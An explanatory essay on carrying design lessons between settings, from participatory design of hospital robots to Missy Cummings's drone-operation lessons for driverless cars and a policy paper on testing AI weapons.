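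Designing for three settings at once makes it harder to mistake a local habit for a general need. An emergency department is hectic, a sleep clinic adapts its procedures to each patient, and rehabilitation staff provide emotional support as well as treatment. If all three teams want a robot to fetch supplies, the need is probably widespread, but the robot may still have to move and signal differently in each building. A full-size model can also reveal problems that a storyboard can't, such as the robot blocking a corridor.

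Bai and colleagues turned their experience into eight guidelines for running such projects, and these are likely to transfer to other settings more easily than the robots. To show that a robot designed for the sleep clinic suits the emergency department, someone would have to try it there. The approach also takes a lot of time. If everyone attended every session, the workshops took 924 hours of participants' time, more than six times the 144 hours in the fire department example. Several departments could divide those hours among them, and each would learn how its needs differed from the others'.

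Missy Cummings, a former US Navy fighter pilot who is now a robotics professor, sat beside military drone operators in their trailers as a PhD student to study how to improve their work. Axios summarises five past mistakes that Cummings sees repeated in driverless cars: delayed communication, confusing controls, badly balanced workloads, poor training and weak plans for emergencies.

The lesson about controls transfers well to other systems because their operators get confused in similar ways. Military operators once shut down a drone's engine when they meant to launch a missile. Some companies now use video game controllers for automated shuttle buses, and Cummings says that confusion over which mode the vehicle was in contributed to a crash in Orlando. In Physics Today's *Q&A* (2026), Cummings describes the same uncertainty in military aircraft: "You're not sure who's in control." The South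 Bend drone that fell because of a forgotten throttle setting had a related problem.

The remedy for delay is less certain. Cummings suggests basing Waymo's remote assistants closer to the cars than the Philippines. But a signal through optical fibre takes only about a tenth of a second to travel from California to Manila and back, and a car at 50 km/h moves about 1.5 metres in that time. Equipment along the route, patchy mobile coverage and the assistant's thinking time can add much more delay. Moving the assistants would help a little, but the company should measure each source of delay before choosing what to fix.

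Emergency plans for one autonomous system transfer only partly to another. A military drone that loses contact may fly to a safe area or land by itself. A driverless car also needs a plan for losing contact, but it has fewer safe places to go, and stopping where it is may block a fire engine. Local firefighters and dispatchers know which streets must stay clear, but a study of military drones would not include them.

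Some researchers also want to carry lessons in the opposite direction. *What Self-driving Car Operations Can Teach Us about Incorporating AI into Weapons*, from the Geneva Centre for Security Policy, uses experience with driverless cars to argue that simulation alone could miss catastrophic faults in AI weapons. This is plausible, but a company can test a car on ordinary streets with a person ready to brake, and nobody can test a weapon in a real battle with an equivalent safeguard. The paper therefore recommends physical test ranges. These would expose weapons to real weather, terrain and radio interference, but someone would still have to decide which civilians, vehicles and buildings to represent there.
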